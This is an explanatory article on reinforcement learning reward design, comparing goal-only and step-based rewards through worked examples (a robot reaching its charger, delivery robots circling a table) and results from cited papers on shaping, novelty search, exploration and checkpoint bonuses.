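# Rewarding the steps or only the goal: how reward functions limit the strategies an agent can discover

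## What does a reward function fix, and what does it leave to the agent?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. The rule that sets the reward is called the reward function. A human designer usually writes this rule, and it defines the task, because whatever earns the highest total counts as correct in training.

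The designer can reward the agent only for reaching the final goal, or also for each step that looks useful on the way. Rewarding steps usually speeds up learning, but it can steer the agent away from strategies the designer did not foresee, or teach it to collect the step rewards instead of doing the task. Designers face this choice whenever they train agents with rewards, from robot arms to language models.

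### A robot and its charger

A small wheeled robot has to cross a room to its charger. The floor is a grid of square cells, and the charger is fifteen cells straight ahead. A table stands over the direct path, about halfway along. The robot can go around the table by moving one lane to the side and later back, which takes seventeen moves. The robot is also low enough to drive under the table, which takes fifteen. The designer, who sees the table from above, has thought only of the route around it.

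In reinforcement learning, the robot's position is called its state, and its four possible moves (forward, back, left, right) are its actions. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each action. A strategy is the behaviour that a policy produces, such as driving under the table. An episode is one attempt to get from the starting cell to the charger.

Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards counting for less:

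G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₃, for example, is the reward three steps from now, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, gives arithmetic that applies to both routes. With γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if the agent needs fifteen steps and 0.99¹⁷ = 0.84 if it needs seventeen, so discounting favours the quicker route. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward would count. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return.

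At the outset the robot has no information about where the charger is, so it has to explore: it must try actions whose results it does not yet know. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. Most of the time the robot takes the action with the highest estimate, choosing at random among equals. With a small probability it takes a random action regardless. After each move, which earns a reward r and leads to a new state s′, the method corrects the estimate:

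Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate η sets the size of the correction, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. (This rule counts the reward of the present move in full, which scales all the returns above by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.)

Suppose every estimate starts at zero and only reaching the charger gives a reward. Every correction is then zero until the robot first reaches the charger by chance, which raises only the estimate for its last move. In a later episode, the move before that one gains value because it leads to a cell with a valuable move. Over many episodes, the value spreads back, cell by cell, to the start.

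### Open and regulative reward functions

The designer could write the robot's reward function in either of these ways:

- **Charger only:** 1 on arrival at the charger, 0 for everything else.
- **Waypoints:** 1 on arrival at the charger, plus 0.1 for the first visit in each episode to each of three waypoints beside the table, 0 for everything else.

The waypoints lie on the seventeen-move route, and a robot that follows it passes them after five, eight and eleven moves. (The state now has to include a record of which waypoints the robot has already visited.)

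The charger-only function is *open*, meaning that it rewards only the final goal and lets the agent choose how to reach it. The waypoint function is *regulative*, meaning that it rewards intermediate steps, or ways of acting, that the designer has chosen. These two terms are rare in papers, where the usual terms are sparse, task-level or outcome rewards for open functions, and dense, shaped or prescriptive rewards for regulative ones.

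The term "shaped" comes from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner and colleagues tried to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping a wooden ball with its beak. They waited a long time for a swipe to reward, but none came. So they rewarded anything that slightly resembled a swipe, at first merely looking at the ball, and then only responses closer and closer to the final form. Within a few minutes the ball was bouncing off the walls of the box. Skinner compared the procedure to a sculptor shaping clay. In reinforcement learning, reward shaping usually means adding extra rewards to the task's own reward to guide learning. The robot's waypoint rewards are permanent, whereas Skinner stopped rewarding the early approximations once the bird had got past them.

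### How often a reward comes and how much it prescribes

The names "sparse" and "dense" suggest a difference in how often rewards arrive. How much a reward function prescribes how the agent reaches the goal is a separate matter. People easily confuse the two because a designer who wants to give rewards more often usually does so by rewarding chosen steps.

Suppose the robot instead loses 1 point for every move until it reaches the charger. It now receives a reward at every step, but that reward is the same on every route. Without discounting, the return is −15 under the table and −17 round it, so the shorter route scores higher whether or not the designer knew of it. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this the minimum-time formulation and regards it as an extreme form of sparse reward, because only the total for a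 whole episode separates a good attempt from a bad one. By contrast, a single bonus for passing the far corner of the table comes at most once an episode but still prescribes a good part of the route.

The same authors write three reward functions for one simulated task, Reacher, in which an arm with two joints must bring its fingertip to a target on a plane:

| Formulation | Reward at each step | End of the episode |
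|---|---|---|
| Guiding | minus the distance to the target; +1 inside it | after 1,000 steps |
| Contact | +1 inside the target; 0 outside | after 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | on reaching the target almost at rest |

Both the guiding and the minimum-time rewards are non-zero at almost every step, but only the guiding reward builds in the assumption that a fingertip closer to the target is always in a better position. Vasan and colleagues warn that guiding rewards reflect the designer's preferred behaviour and can bias the solution the agent finds.

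A reward can also be sparse in space or in time. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) distinguishes spatial sparsity, where few of the possible actions earn a high reward, from temporal sparsity, where the reward comes only after a long sequence of actions. Either can occur without the other. A charger that filled a whole wall of the room would be easy to hit but would give a reward only at the end of the trip, so the reward would be sparse in time but not in space. A reward available at every step, but only for one exact motor setting, would be sparse in space but not in time. The two kinds of sparsity slow learning by very different amounts, and neither measures how much of the route the designer has specified.

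### Freedom in principle and freedom in practice

A reward function leaves an agent freedom in two senses. Freedom in principle refers to which policies are best under the reward function, and freedom in practice refers to which policies the agent can reach from its starting point with the training it gets.

Freedom in principle is a matter of calculation, at least for a robot in a small room. With γ at 0.99 the two routes earn these returns:

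| Route | Charger only | Waypoints |
|---|---|---|
| Under the table, 15 moves | 0.860 | 0.860 |
| Round the table, 17 moves | 0.843 | 1.120 |

The waypoint rewards have reversed the ranking of the two routes. A robot that learned perfectly from them would go round the table, and further training would not change that, because going round now has the higher return. Even small waypoint rewards would be enough to do this. Under the open reward, the shorter route's return is only 0.017 higher, and three waypoints worth 0.01 each would add about 0.028 to the longer route's return.

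The strategies an agent finds in practice depend not only on the reward function but also on the learning method, how the agent explores, and the policy it starts with. According to Murphy, policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy little by little in the direction that raises its return, provably converge to a local optimum for many common types of policy. A local optimum is a strategy that no small change improves, though a very different strategy might be better. An agent can therefore settle on a mediocre strategy even when another would earn more reward.

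Vasan and colleagues changed this kind of freedom while keeping the task the same. In the minimum-time formulation, an agent that runs out of time returns to a starting position and the episode continues, so the time limit isn't part of the task. They varied the limit and counted how often an untrained policy reached the goal within 20,000 steps in Reacher and in Ball-in-Cup, another simulated control task. The count changed substantially with the limit, and the agents learned better at limits where the count was higher. A short limit gives the agent less time to find the goal, but a long one can leave it stuck in situations from which it learns nothing.

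A reward function that leaves the best strategy open to the agent can also make that strategy harder to find. Under the charger-only reward, the short route is best, but a robot that never happens to reach the charger learns no route at all. Rewarding the waypoints means the short route is no longer the best answer, but it may also be what gets the robot across the room. Potential-based shaping, one way of rewarding steps, changes what the agent tries early in training without changing which policies are best.

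### A matter of degree

An open reward function still favours some strategies over others. The charger-only reward favours the shorter route only because the discount factor γ is below 1. If γ were 1, both routes would have a return of 1, so a designer who picks 0.99 is choosing to reward speed.

Vastola and Rajan analyse a model in which we can count what a reward leaves undecided. An agent chases a target by choosing a velocity at each time step. Its return rewards closeness to the target at the end and subtracts a penalty for effort, proportional to the square of each velocity. In their simulations, the agent moves in a plane for ten time steps, so it chooses twenty numbers. The closeness term depends only on the two coordinates of the end point, so every path to the same end point scores the same on that term. The effort penalty settles the other eighteen degrees of freedom. By the end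 of learning, the velocities at all ten steps are identical, so the path is straight, although nobody specified a straight line.

A survey of evolutionary robotics arranges many such cases on a scale. In that field, researchers test a population of robot controllers, score each one with a fitness function, and copy the best with random changes to form the next generation. The fitness function does the work of a reward function, although it usually scores a whole trial at once. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2009), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, sorted the functions in use by how much prior knowledge of the solution the designer had put into them:

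| Class of fitness function | Designer's knowledge | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | reproducing known correct outputs |
| Behavioural | High | acting in ways the designer expects to work |
| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | a simple ability first, then harder ones |
| Tailored | Moderate | a mixture of chosen behaviour and task completion |
| Environmental incremental | Moderate | the task, in surroundings that grow harder |
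| Competitive and co-competitive | Very low to moderate | doing well against other evolving robots |
| Aggregate | Very low | success at the whole task, by any means |

The seven classes rest on a distinction between behavioural terms, which measure how the robot acts, and aggregate terms, which measure what it has achieved. A designer using a behavioural term to evolve robots that avoid obstacles might reward turning whenever the front sensors detect something close. Nelson and colleagues point out that such robots are learning to turn when their sensors fire, which is more specific than learning not to collide. For a robot that gathers objects, an aggregate function would simply count the objects at the nest when the trial ends.

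Many functions fall between these cases. If a robot must find a light, a reward for reaching it by any means is aggregate, and a reward for time spent facing it is behavioural. A reward that rises as the robot gets closer measures progress without specifying any particular movement, but Nelson and colleagues observe that it contains the assumption that nearer is better. That assumption can be false among walls and corridors, where the way to the light may first lead away from it. The distance term in the guiding version of Reacher relies on the same assumption, with less risk because no walls stand between the fingertip and the target.

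Nelson and colleagues want robots to find control strategies that nobody has thought of, and they argue that behavioural and incremental functions mainly refine strategies that people already designed. The results they survey only partly support this. The most complex behaviours evolved by then combined three or four simpler ones. Most of the examples they cite came from functions with little built-in knowledge, but one came from a function that selected fairly narrowly for a known solution.

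They also acknowledge a drawback of the open end of the scale. If no controller in the first generation can do any part of the task that counts, an aggregate function gives all of them the same score, so selection can't favor any of them and evolution never starts. Researchers call this the bootstrap problem. The robot that never stumbles on its charger has the same problem, because its reward function allows any strategy but gives it no feedback for finding one.

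Even an aggregate function lets in some of the designer's ideas. The designer also chooses the sensors, the motors, the training environment and the starting conditions, and each choice can build in knowledge of a solution. For example, a robot built ten centimetres taller would not fit under the table, whatever behaviour its reward function rewarded.

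## How does rewarding steps change the strategies an agent finds?

Step rewards can limit an agent by changing which strategy is best, which the designer can fix only by altering the rewards. They can also change what the agent encounters in training so that it settles on a worse strategy, in which case more exploration may be enough for it to find the best one.

### The size of bonus that changes the best route

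The waypoint rewards beside the table made the longer route the best one. A smaller example shows exactly how large a bonus causes such a reversal.

An agent earns 10 for reaching a goal, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The designer knows a six-step route but has not noticed a four-step one. A reward at step n is multiplied by 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, so the four-step route is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 and the six-step route 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90. Adding a bonus b at steps 2 and 4 of the six-step route raises its return by 0.9b + 0.9³b = 1.629b. The difference between the routes was 1.385, so the six-step route has the higher return once b exceeds 1.385/1.629, or about 0.85.

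| Bonus b | Four-step route | Six-step route | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.29 | 5.90 | four steps |
| 0.5 | 7.29 | 6.72 | four steps |
| 1 | 7.29 | 7.53 | six steps |
| 2 | 7.29 | 9.16 | six steps |

A bonus of less than a tenth of the goal reward can switch a perfect learner from the short route to a longer one. The switch is abrupt: the learner always takes the short route at b = 0.84 and never takes it at b = 0.86. After the switch, its return from the goal reward alone is 19 per cent lower than it could have been. The threshold also depends on γ. At γ = 0.99, the short route's return is only 0.19 higher, so two bonuses of 0.10 are enough to give the longer route the higher return.

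### A general threshold

Wu, Kang and Yin (2026), in *IncentRL*, derive bounds of this kind for any task with finitely many states and actions. They start from the task's own reward r and subtract a penalty for outcomes the designer does not want:

r_β(s, a) = r(s, a) − β c(s, a)

Here c(s, a) is a penalty that measures how far the outcomes of action a in state s depart from the designer's preferred outcomes, and β sets the penalty's weight. IncentRL uses a Kullback–Leibler divergence for c, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. The bounds hold for any penalty between 0 and a fixed maximum C_max.

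The argument is short. An agent that maximises the combined reward will leave the task's best strategy only if the penalties it avoids are worth at least as much as the task reward it gives up. A penalty of at most C_max at every step, for ever, adds up to at most C_max/(1 − γ). Therefore:

task return lost ≤ β × (penalties avoided) ≤ β C_max/(1 − γ)

The same reasoning works for bonuses. In the two-route example, the left-hand inequality becomes 1.385 ≤ 1.629b, which is the threshold of 0.85 again.

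If every state has a single best action under the task reward, a small enough bonus is certain to leave the task's best policy unchanged. Let Δ be the smallest amount by which any other action falls short of the best one. The same actions stay best if β C_max/(1 − γ) is below Δ. In the two-route example, if the agent chooses only which route to enter, Δ is 1.385 and the condition guarantees that the best route stays best for any b below 0.14. The real threshold is six times higher, because the guarantee allows for a bonus at every step forever and the designer gives only two. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose, especially when γ is close to 1, and that a designer may not know Δ.

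In some problems the bound is exact. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that chooses once between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns 0 and matches the designer's preferences perfectly. The penalty on the first action is log 4, about 1.39. The agent switches to the second action at β = 1/log 4, about 0.72, and its task return falls abruptly from 1 to 0.

If two strategies tie, there is no threshold. If a second four-step route were also worth 7.29, any bonus above zero on one of the two would make it the only best route. The agent would still earn the same task reward, but it would have one best strategy instead of two. Keeping bonuses small therefore protects performance better than it protects variety. At the other extreme, as β grows without limit, the best strategy is the one with the lowest total penalty, and the task reward matters only for breaking ties between strategies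 with the same total penalty.

Wu and colleagues also tested a small β in DoorKey, a simulated grid world where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They penalised the agent according to its straight-line distance from the goal, although fetching the key can mean moving away from the goal. After two million training steps, the agents succeeded 98 per cent of the time with β = 0.01 and 90.5 per cent without the penalty, averaged over three runs each. Three runs is a small sample. The penalty also never falls to zero, so it penalises the agent for every step it takes. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the distance information from the effect of penalising each step.

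### Allowing several ways but not others

A designer who would accept any of several strategies might try to reward them all equally and everything else less. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) proves that this is sometimes impossible with Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Most reinforcement learning uses rewards of this kind.

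One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions, and the designer accepts only policies that use each action in exactly one state. A traffic rule for delivery robots has the same structure. The robots shuttle between a west dock and an east dock with a table in the middle, and on each trip a robot passes the table on its north or south side. The designer wants all the robots to circle the table in the same direction, so that they never meet head-on, but doesn't mind which direction.

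| Going east | Going west | Path | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| north side | south side | clockwise | yes |
| south side | north side | anticlockwise | yes |
| north side | north side | back and forth | no |
| south side | south side | back and forth | no |

Let E_N be the discounted total that a robot earns on its eastward trips if it makes them all on the north side, and define E_S, W_N and W_S in the same way. The returns of the four policies are then:

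- clockwise: E_N + W_S
- anticlockwise: E_S + W_N
- north side only: E_N + W_N
- south side only: E_S + W_S

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to E_N + E_S + W_N + W_S, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. So no choice of rewards can give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or how actions change the state does not make this possible in their example either.

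The designer can still reward going east on the north side and west on the south side. Clockwise driving then earns the most, but anticlockwise driving, which is also acceptable, earns less than either of the forbidden policies. Rewarding only deliveries gives both directions the same reward, but the forbidden policies earn that reward too. With a Markov reward, the designer must therefore either favour one direction, which the task doesn't require, or allow unsafe policies.

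Skalse and Abate (2024) state in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward can make exactly a given set of policies optimal if and only if there is a list of allowed actions for each state and the set contains every policy that keeps to those lists. A reward can therefore let the robot choose either side on each trip, but it cannot make the correct side on the way back depend on the side the robot took on the way out. This limit doesn't affect a designer who wants only one deterministic policy, because each list can then contain a single action.

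The designer's task is easier if every acceptable policy must earn more reward than every unacceptable one, but the acceptable policies don't have to tie. Suppose the only forbidden policy is driving on the south side both ways. Giving a smaller reward for the south side in each direction ranks that policy last, as required. But a robot that learned perfectly would then drive on the north side both ways and never use the two circular routes that the designer also allows.

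Such cases are not rare, at least in small problems. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward that made exactly those policies optimal. The share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other, as they would for a designer who wants to allow different strategies. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. The designer has to know the environment to use it, and some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

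Adding memory to the state solves the traffic problem. If the state includes the side of the table that the robot used on its last trip, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever it uses the other side. Both circular routes then receive the same reward, and driving back and forth on one side receives none. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* when memory is necessary. For a Markov reward to be enough, putting the same step in front of two possible futures must not reverse or strengthen the preference between them. The traffic rule violates this condition because the better way back depends on how the robot went out. Bowling and colleagues note that a reward based on the whole history can express any preferences that meet the standard axioms of rational choice, but computing it may require a complete memory of that history.

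A reward machine is a more compact form of memory, a small automaton that changes its internal state when certain events occur and sets the reward accordingly. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) point out in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* that reward machines typically cannot count without limit. A reward machine could enforce the traffic rule, but not a rule that a robot must make equal numbers of clockwise and anticlockwise circuits over a run of any length. The paper proposes a more expressive language with built-in memory for such tasks.

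Another solution uses several rewards, each with a minimum that the agent must reach. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) applies this to the two-state example. In the traffic version, the designer counts southern trips, discounted at γ = 0.9. The total is 0 for a robot that always goes north, 10 for one that always goes south, and 4.74 or 5.26 for the two circular routes. Requiring a total between 2 and 8 rules out the first two policies and allows the circular routes, which are the acceptable ones. Miura proves that enough such limits can separate acceptable from unacceptable deterministic policies whenever the two groups differ in how often they take some action in some state. The proof does not cover policies that act at random. A robot that tosses a coin before every trip has an expected total of 5, so it meets the requirement even though it often drives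 into oncoming traffic. No further limit could exclude it and still allow both circular routes, because its expected total on any reward is the average of theirs.

### When training misses the best route

Suppose the designer in the two-route example chooses a bonus of 0.5, which is below the threshold. The four-step route is still best, at 7.29 against 6.72, but the agent may not find it.

Suppose the agent has four possible moves at every step and the two routes split at the first. An untrained agent moves at random, so its chance of following the four-step route is (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256, and its chance of following the six-step route is 1 in 4,096. Without bonuses, it will probably discover the short route first. If the long route has bonuses, the agent has a 1 in 16 chance of reaching the first one in two moves. After a few such visits, its estimate of the value of moving towards the bonus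 is above zero, and it makes that move whenever it isn't exploring. If it explores on 10 per cent of its moves, it now chooses the first step of the short route only 2.5 per cent of the time. The other three steps are still random, so its chance of completing the short route in a given attempt falls to 1 in 2,560, a tenth of what it was, even though the route is as good as before. With enough attempts the agent would still find it, but if a designer stops training early, or reduces exploration once the agent seems competent, the agent will have learned the long route.

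A reward can also lead an agent towards a dead end. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call a problem "deceptive" if a reasonable learning method that follows the score will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. Their everyday example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you have to push them together first, which looks like a step in the wrong direction.

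Lehman and Stanley tested this with simulated robots in two walled mazes. A small neural network controlled each robot, using six sensors that measured the distance to obstacles and four that indicated the direction of the goal. They evolved a population of 250 networks, scoring each one by a constant minus its robot's distance from the goal at the end of the trial. A robot that ended at the goal got the highest possible score, so rewarding closeness did not change which behaviour was best. But both mazes had dead ends close to the goal, and in the harder maze, the robot had to pass through places with much lower scores before it could reach the goal.

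For comparison, Lehman and Stanley ran the same evolutionary method with two other scores. One was a random number. The other rewarded *novelty*, meaning how far from other robots a robot ended up:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

The sum runs over the k robots whose final positions μᵢ lay nearest to the final position x. These robots could come from the current population or from an archive of earlier robots that were novel at the time. The score did not depend on the goal's location. The program used that location only to stop the run once a robot finished within five units of the goal. Each method had 40 runs on each maze, with up to 250,000 trials per run.

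| Score | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random number | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

Only the score differed, so the evolutionary method did not cause the poor result in the hard maze. Rewarding closeness did no better there than selecting robots at random. Given the bootstrap problem, the random runs also roughly indicate how an open reward would have performed. Compared with the random runs, rewarding progress helped a good deal in the medium maze but not at all in the hard one. Novelty search was also faster in the medium maze, needing about 18,000 trials on average, compared with 56,000 for the distance score.

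Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes to be deceptive, so the counts do not measure how often ordinary tasks are deceptive. They also tried a more natural task, in which a simulated two-legged robot had to walk as far as it could in 15 seconds. Under the usual score, distance travelled, a robot that falls a long way forward can score higher than one that starts to swing its legs in rhythm but topples at once. More than 40 per cent of the 50 runs with that score ended in gaits of fewer than four steps. With novelty as the score, 80 per cent of runs produced a rhythmic gait, and the best robots walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 for the distance score. The best gait covered 13.7 metres, about twice as far as the best from the distance score.

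### Where novelty search fails

Novelty search depends on a limited range of possible behaviors. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, a robot could always reach somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs. Search using the distance score solved it in 2, so it was still not a good alternative.

The designer also has to decide what counts as different behaviour. In the mazes, it was where the robot stopped, which is a useful hint when the task is to get somewhere. This measure could be quite imprecise. Novelty search still solved the hard maze when Lehman and Stanley divided it into only 16 squares and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical, though it took about three times as long. It did much worse when they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, solving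 the maze in 11 of 40 runs. That measure treats robots equally far from the goal as the same, even if they are in quite different parts of the maze, so a robot that has started along the right path can look no different from one in a dead end.

Novelty search also doesn't reward improving a solution it has already found, since a slightly better walk is hardly a new kind of behaviour. Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty search to find a rough solution, then refining that solution with an ordinary score.

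## How much sooner does an agent learn when steps are rewarded?

An agent with an open reward function has nothing to learn from until its first success. How long that takes depends on the distance to the goal and on how far a wrong move sets the agent back.

In a corridor with the goal n cells ahead, an untrained agent picks one of two actions at random. If the actions are a step forward and a step back (which has no effect at the start), the agent needs n(n + 1) moves on average to reach the goal, or 420 for 20 cells. If the second action returns the agent to the start, the average is 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2, or about 2.1 million moves for 20 cells, and each additional cell roughly doubles it. Stacking blocks resembles the second corridor, because one wrong move can bring down the whole tower.

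Step rewards shorten the wait, but a designer can also shorten it without choosing any steps.

### A penalty for every move

Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, studied agents that start without knowing where the goal is. Earlier work had concluded that such agents need exponential time unless they use a more elaborate learning method. Koenig and Simmons proved that ordinary Q-learning needs only polynomial time if the designer makes a small change, either penalising the agent for every action or changing the initial values of its estimates. Polynomial time means that the number of moves grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of states.

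In the first version, every estimate starts at 0 and every move earns −1. With a learning rate of 1, the estimate for a move becomes −1 plus the discounted best estimate in the next state. Any action the agent has tried therefore has an estimate of −1 or lower, while untried actions remain at 0. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will choose untried actions first. If it keeps circling through familiar states, the estimates for the actions it repeats keep falling until it leaves.

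The second version keeps the goal-only reward but starts the estimates high. If the goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, an estimate that starts at 1 drops to 0.9 after a try that doesn't reach the goal, so untried actions again have the highest estimates. If the estimates start at zero, as in the charger example, the agent wanders at random until it first reaches the goal.

In a paper from 1993, Koenig and Simmons, in *Exploration with and without a Map*, give the limit for the penalty version as order n³ moves in a world with n states. They also describe a world that is hard for any agent without prior information. The states form a row, and from state i the agent can move forward to state i + 1 or jump back to any earlier state. In the worst case, it tries every backward jump before the forward move and has to walk back each time. An agent that always walks back by the shortest route then needs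 (n³ − n)/6 moves in total. An agent that moves at random does far worse:

| States | Random moves (average) | Systematic search (worst case) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 | 20 |
| 10 | about 703,000 | 165 |
| 15 | about 161 billion | 560 |

Q-learning with the penalty may need more moves than the systematic search, but the number of moves still grows no faster than n³. No method that starts without information has a better worst case over all worlds, though remembering a map helps in some of them. In another example, with 101 states, Q-learning can need at least 62,475 moves, while a version that keeps a map never needs more than 3,974.

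In the penalty version, the agent avoids the exponential wait even though the minimum-time reward prescribes no steps. A fair test of step rewards should therefore compare them both with random wandering and with an open reward combined with good exploration.

The penalty can still alter the task when there are traps. *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2000) compares goal rewards with action penalties for robots near steep slopes or staircases, where arriving usually matters more than arriving quickly. If a fall ends the episode, the penalties stop too, so a robot far from its goal might get a higher total reward by driving down the stairs than by continuing to the goal.

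The 1996 guarantee also requires that an action always have the same effect in a given state. When effects vary, a few unlucky tries can push the estimate for a good action below that of a worse one, and an agent that always follows the highest estimate may never try the good action again. *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and DeJong, 2005) proved that high starting values and a small, constant learning rate keep the estimates from falling far below the true values, with high probability after each update. It did not prove that learning then takes polynomial time.

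High starting values were tested on a chain with a reward of 10 at one end and an easily reached reward of 1 at the other. Agents with low starting values quickly settled on the smaller reward and took an extremely long time to leave it, even though they explored on 10 per cent of their moves. Agents that moved purely at random during training found the better policy sooner. Agents with high starting values did best, and their advantage grew exponentially with the length of the chain.

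### Checkpoints that every route must pass

Even n³ is too many moves when a task has millions of states, and then the designer's knowledge becomes valuable. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, calculate how much time rewarded checkpoints save. They use value iteration, a method for an agent that already has a complete map of the task. Each sweep updates the value V of every state s from the values of its neighbours:

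Vₖ₊₁(s) = max [r(s, a) + γVₖ(s′)]

The maximum runs over the actions a, and s′ is the state that a leads to. All values start at zero, and reaching the goal earns B. After the first sweep, only states one step from the goal have a value above zero. After k sweeps, a state d steps from the goal has the value γᵈ⁻¹B if d ≤ k, and zero otherwise. An agent that always moves to the neighbour with the highest value can reach the goal from the start once the number of sweeps equals the distance between them.

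In a four-by-four maze from the paper, that distance is eight steps, so an agent rewarded only at the goal needs eight sweeps. The route passes two checkpoints that the agent cannot revisit. If each gives a reward, value spreads from both checkpoints and the goal at the same time. The agent then needs only three sweeps, because the longest gap between one reward and the next is three steps.

The agent still takes the shortest route. Every route must pass the same checkpoints in the same order, so a detour earns no extra bonuses and only delays the rewards.

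These figures count sweeps over a known map, so they don't directly measure how many trials an agent needs when it has to discover the map. Some sweeps also take more computation than others. The robot's waypoints beside the table leave a longest gap of six moves, so six sweeps would find the seventeen-move route, while the charger-only reward would need fifteen to find the route under the table. But recording which of the three waypoints the robot has visited turns each cell into eight states, so six sweeps over these states involve as many updates as 48 sweeps of the original room. Zhai and colleagues avoid this complication by comparing both rewards on the same set of states.

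### Checkpoints on some routes only

Most tasks allow several routes with different checkpoints, so the agent may go from one nearby checkpoint to the next and take a roundabout route to the goal. In a small example from Zhai and colleagues, one or two sweeps are enough for the agent to reach the goal by way of the checkpoints. With more sweeps and a suitable ratio of goal reward to checkpoint bonuses, it finds the shortest path.

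One case of the theorem guarantees that the agent heads for the nearest checkpoint. Suppose that checkpoint is d steps away, each checkpoint gives a bonus of b, and any two checkpoints are at least h steps apart. Going straight to the nearest one earns at least γᵈ⁻¹b. An agent that starts in another direction gets its first bonus at least one step later, so it can earn at most γᵈb/(1 − γʰ), the value of an endless series of bonuses h steps apart. Going straight to the nearest checkpoint is always better if γ + γʰ is below 1 and the goal reward is less than b/(1 − γʰ).

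With γ at 0.9, the first condition requires checkpoints to be at least 22 steps apart, but those in the paper's small mazes are much closer together. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are stricter than necessary, and agents in their experiments succeed even when the conditions don't hold.

### What the bonuses saved in training

Zhai and colleagues trained Q-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, in mazes. One maze had a single path. Agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and, in one version, a reward of 1 for their first visit to each marked square. Another maze, called 3-Door, had three routes blocked by locked doors, and agents received a bonus of 2 for picking up a key or opening a door. For each result, the researchers trained 100 separate agents and tested each one once.

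| Task | Training episodes | Successes, goal only | Successes, with bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single path | 18 | 6 of 100 | 59 of 100 |
| Single path | 36 | 10 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| 3-Door | 40 | 3 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| 3-Door | 80 | 10 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| 3-Door | 160 | 74 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Three methods that train neural networks (DQN, A2C and PPO) also learned faster with bonuses for steps. The goal-only agents received no penalty for each move, so the comparison omits the strongest alternative that leaves the strategy up to the agent.

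A fourth maze, 4-Door, showed what the bonuses can cost. Its shortest route took 12 steps and had the fewest doors, while a longer route offered more bonuses. Zhai and colleagues kept the bonuses at 2 and compared a goal reward of 10 with one of 1,000:

| Training episodes | Average steps, goal worth 10 | Average steps, goal worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| 750 | 22.9 | 19.4 |
| 1,550 | 23.4 | 13.0 |
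| 3,150 | 24.0 | 12.2 |

The discount factor explains the difference. At γ = 0.9, a goal reward of 10 is worth 3.14 after 12 steps and 0.89 after 24. Taking the short route therefore gains only 2.25, less than the extra bonuses on the long route. With a goal reward of 1,000, the gain is 225, far more than the long route's 12 points of bonuses. All 100 agents with the larger goal reward could reach the goal after 150 episodes, but they needed ten times as many episodes to come close to the shortest route.

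Zhai and colleagues also trained agents on a small version of the game Pacman. The player must eat every food pellet before a ghost catches it, and earns 10 for winning and −10 for losing. The table gives the share of 1,000 test games won, from ten training runs with 100 games each:

| Extra reward | After 500 episodes | After 1,000 | After 1,500 | After 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 96.0% |
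| 1 per pellet | 33.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 per pellet | 57.8% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| 1 per pellet, 1 per move survived | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 12.9% |

After 1,000 episodes, agents rewarded for eating food won 93.6 per cent of games, compared with 0.6 per cent for agents without that reward. By 2,500 episodes, their lead was less than two percentage points. The food reward saved several hundred episodes of training but made little difference to how well the agents eventually played. It was a fairly safe bonus because the player has to eat every pellet to win and can eat each one only once. The survival reward has neither property, and agents that received it concentrated on dodging the ghost, neglected the food and eventually got caught.

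### Ruling out parts of the world

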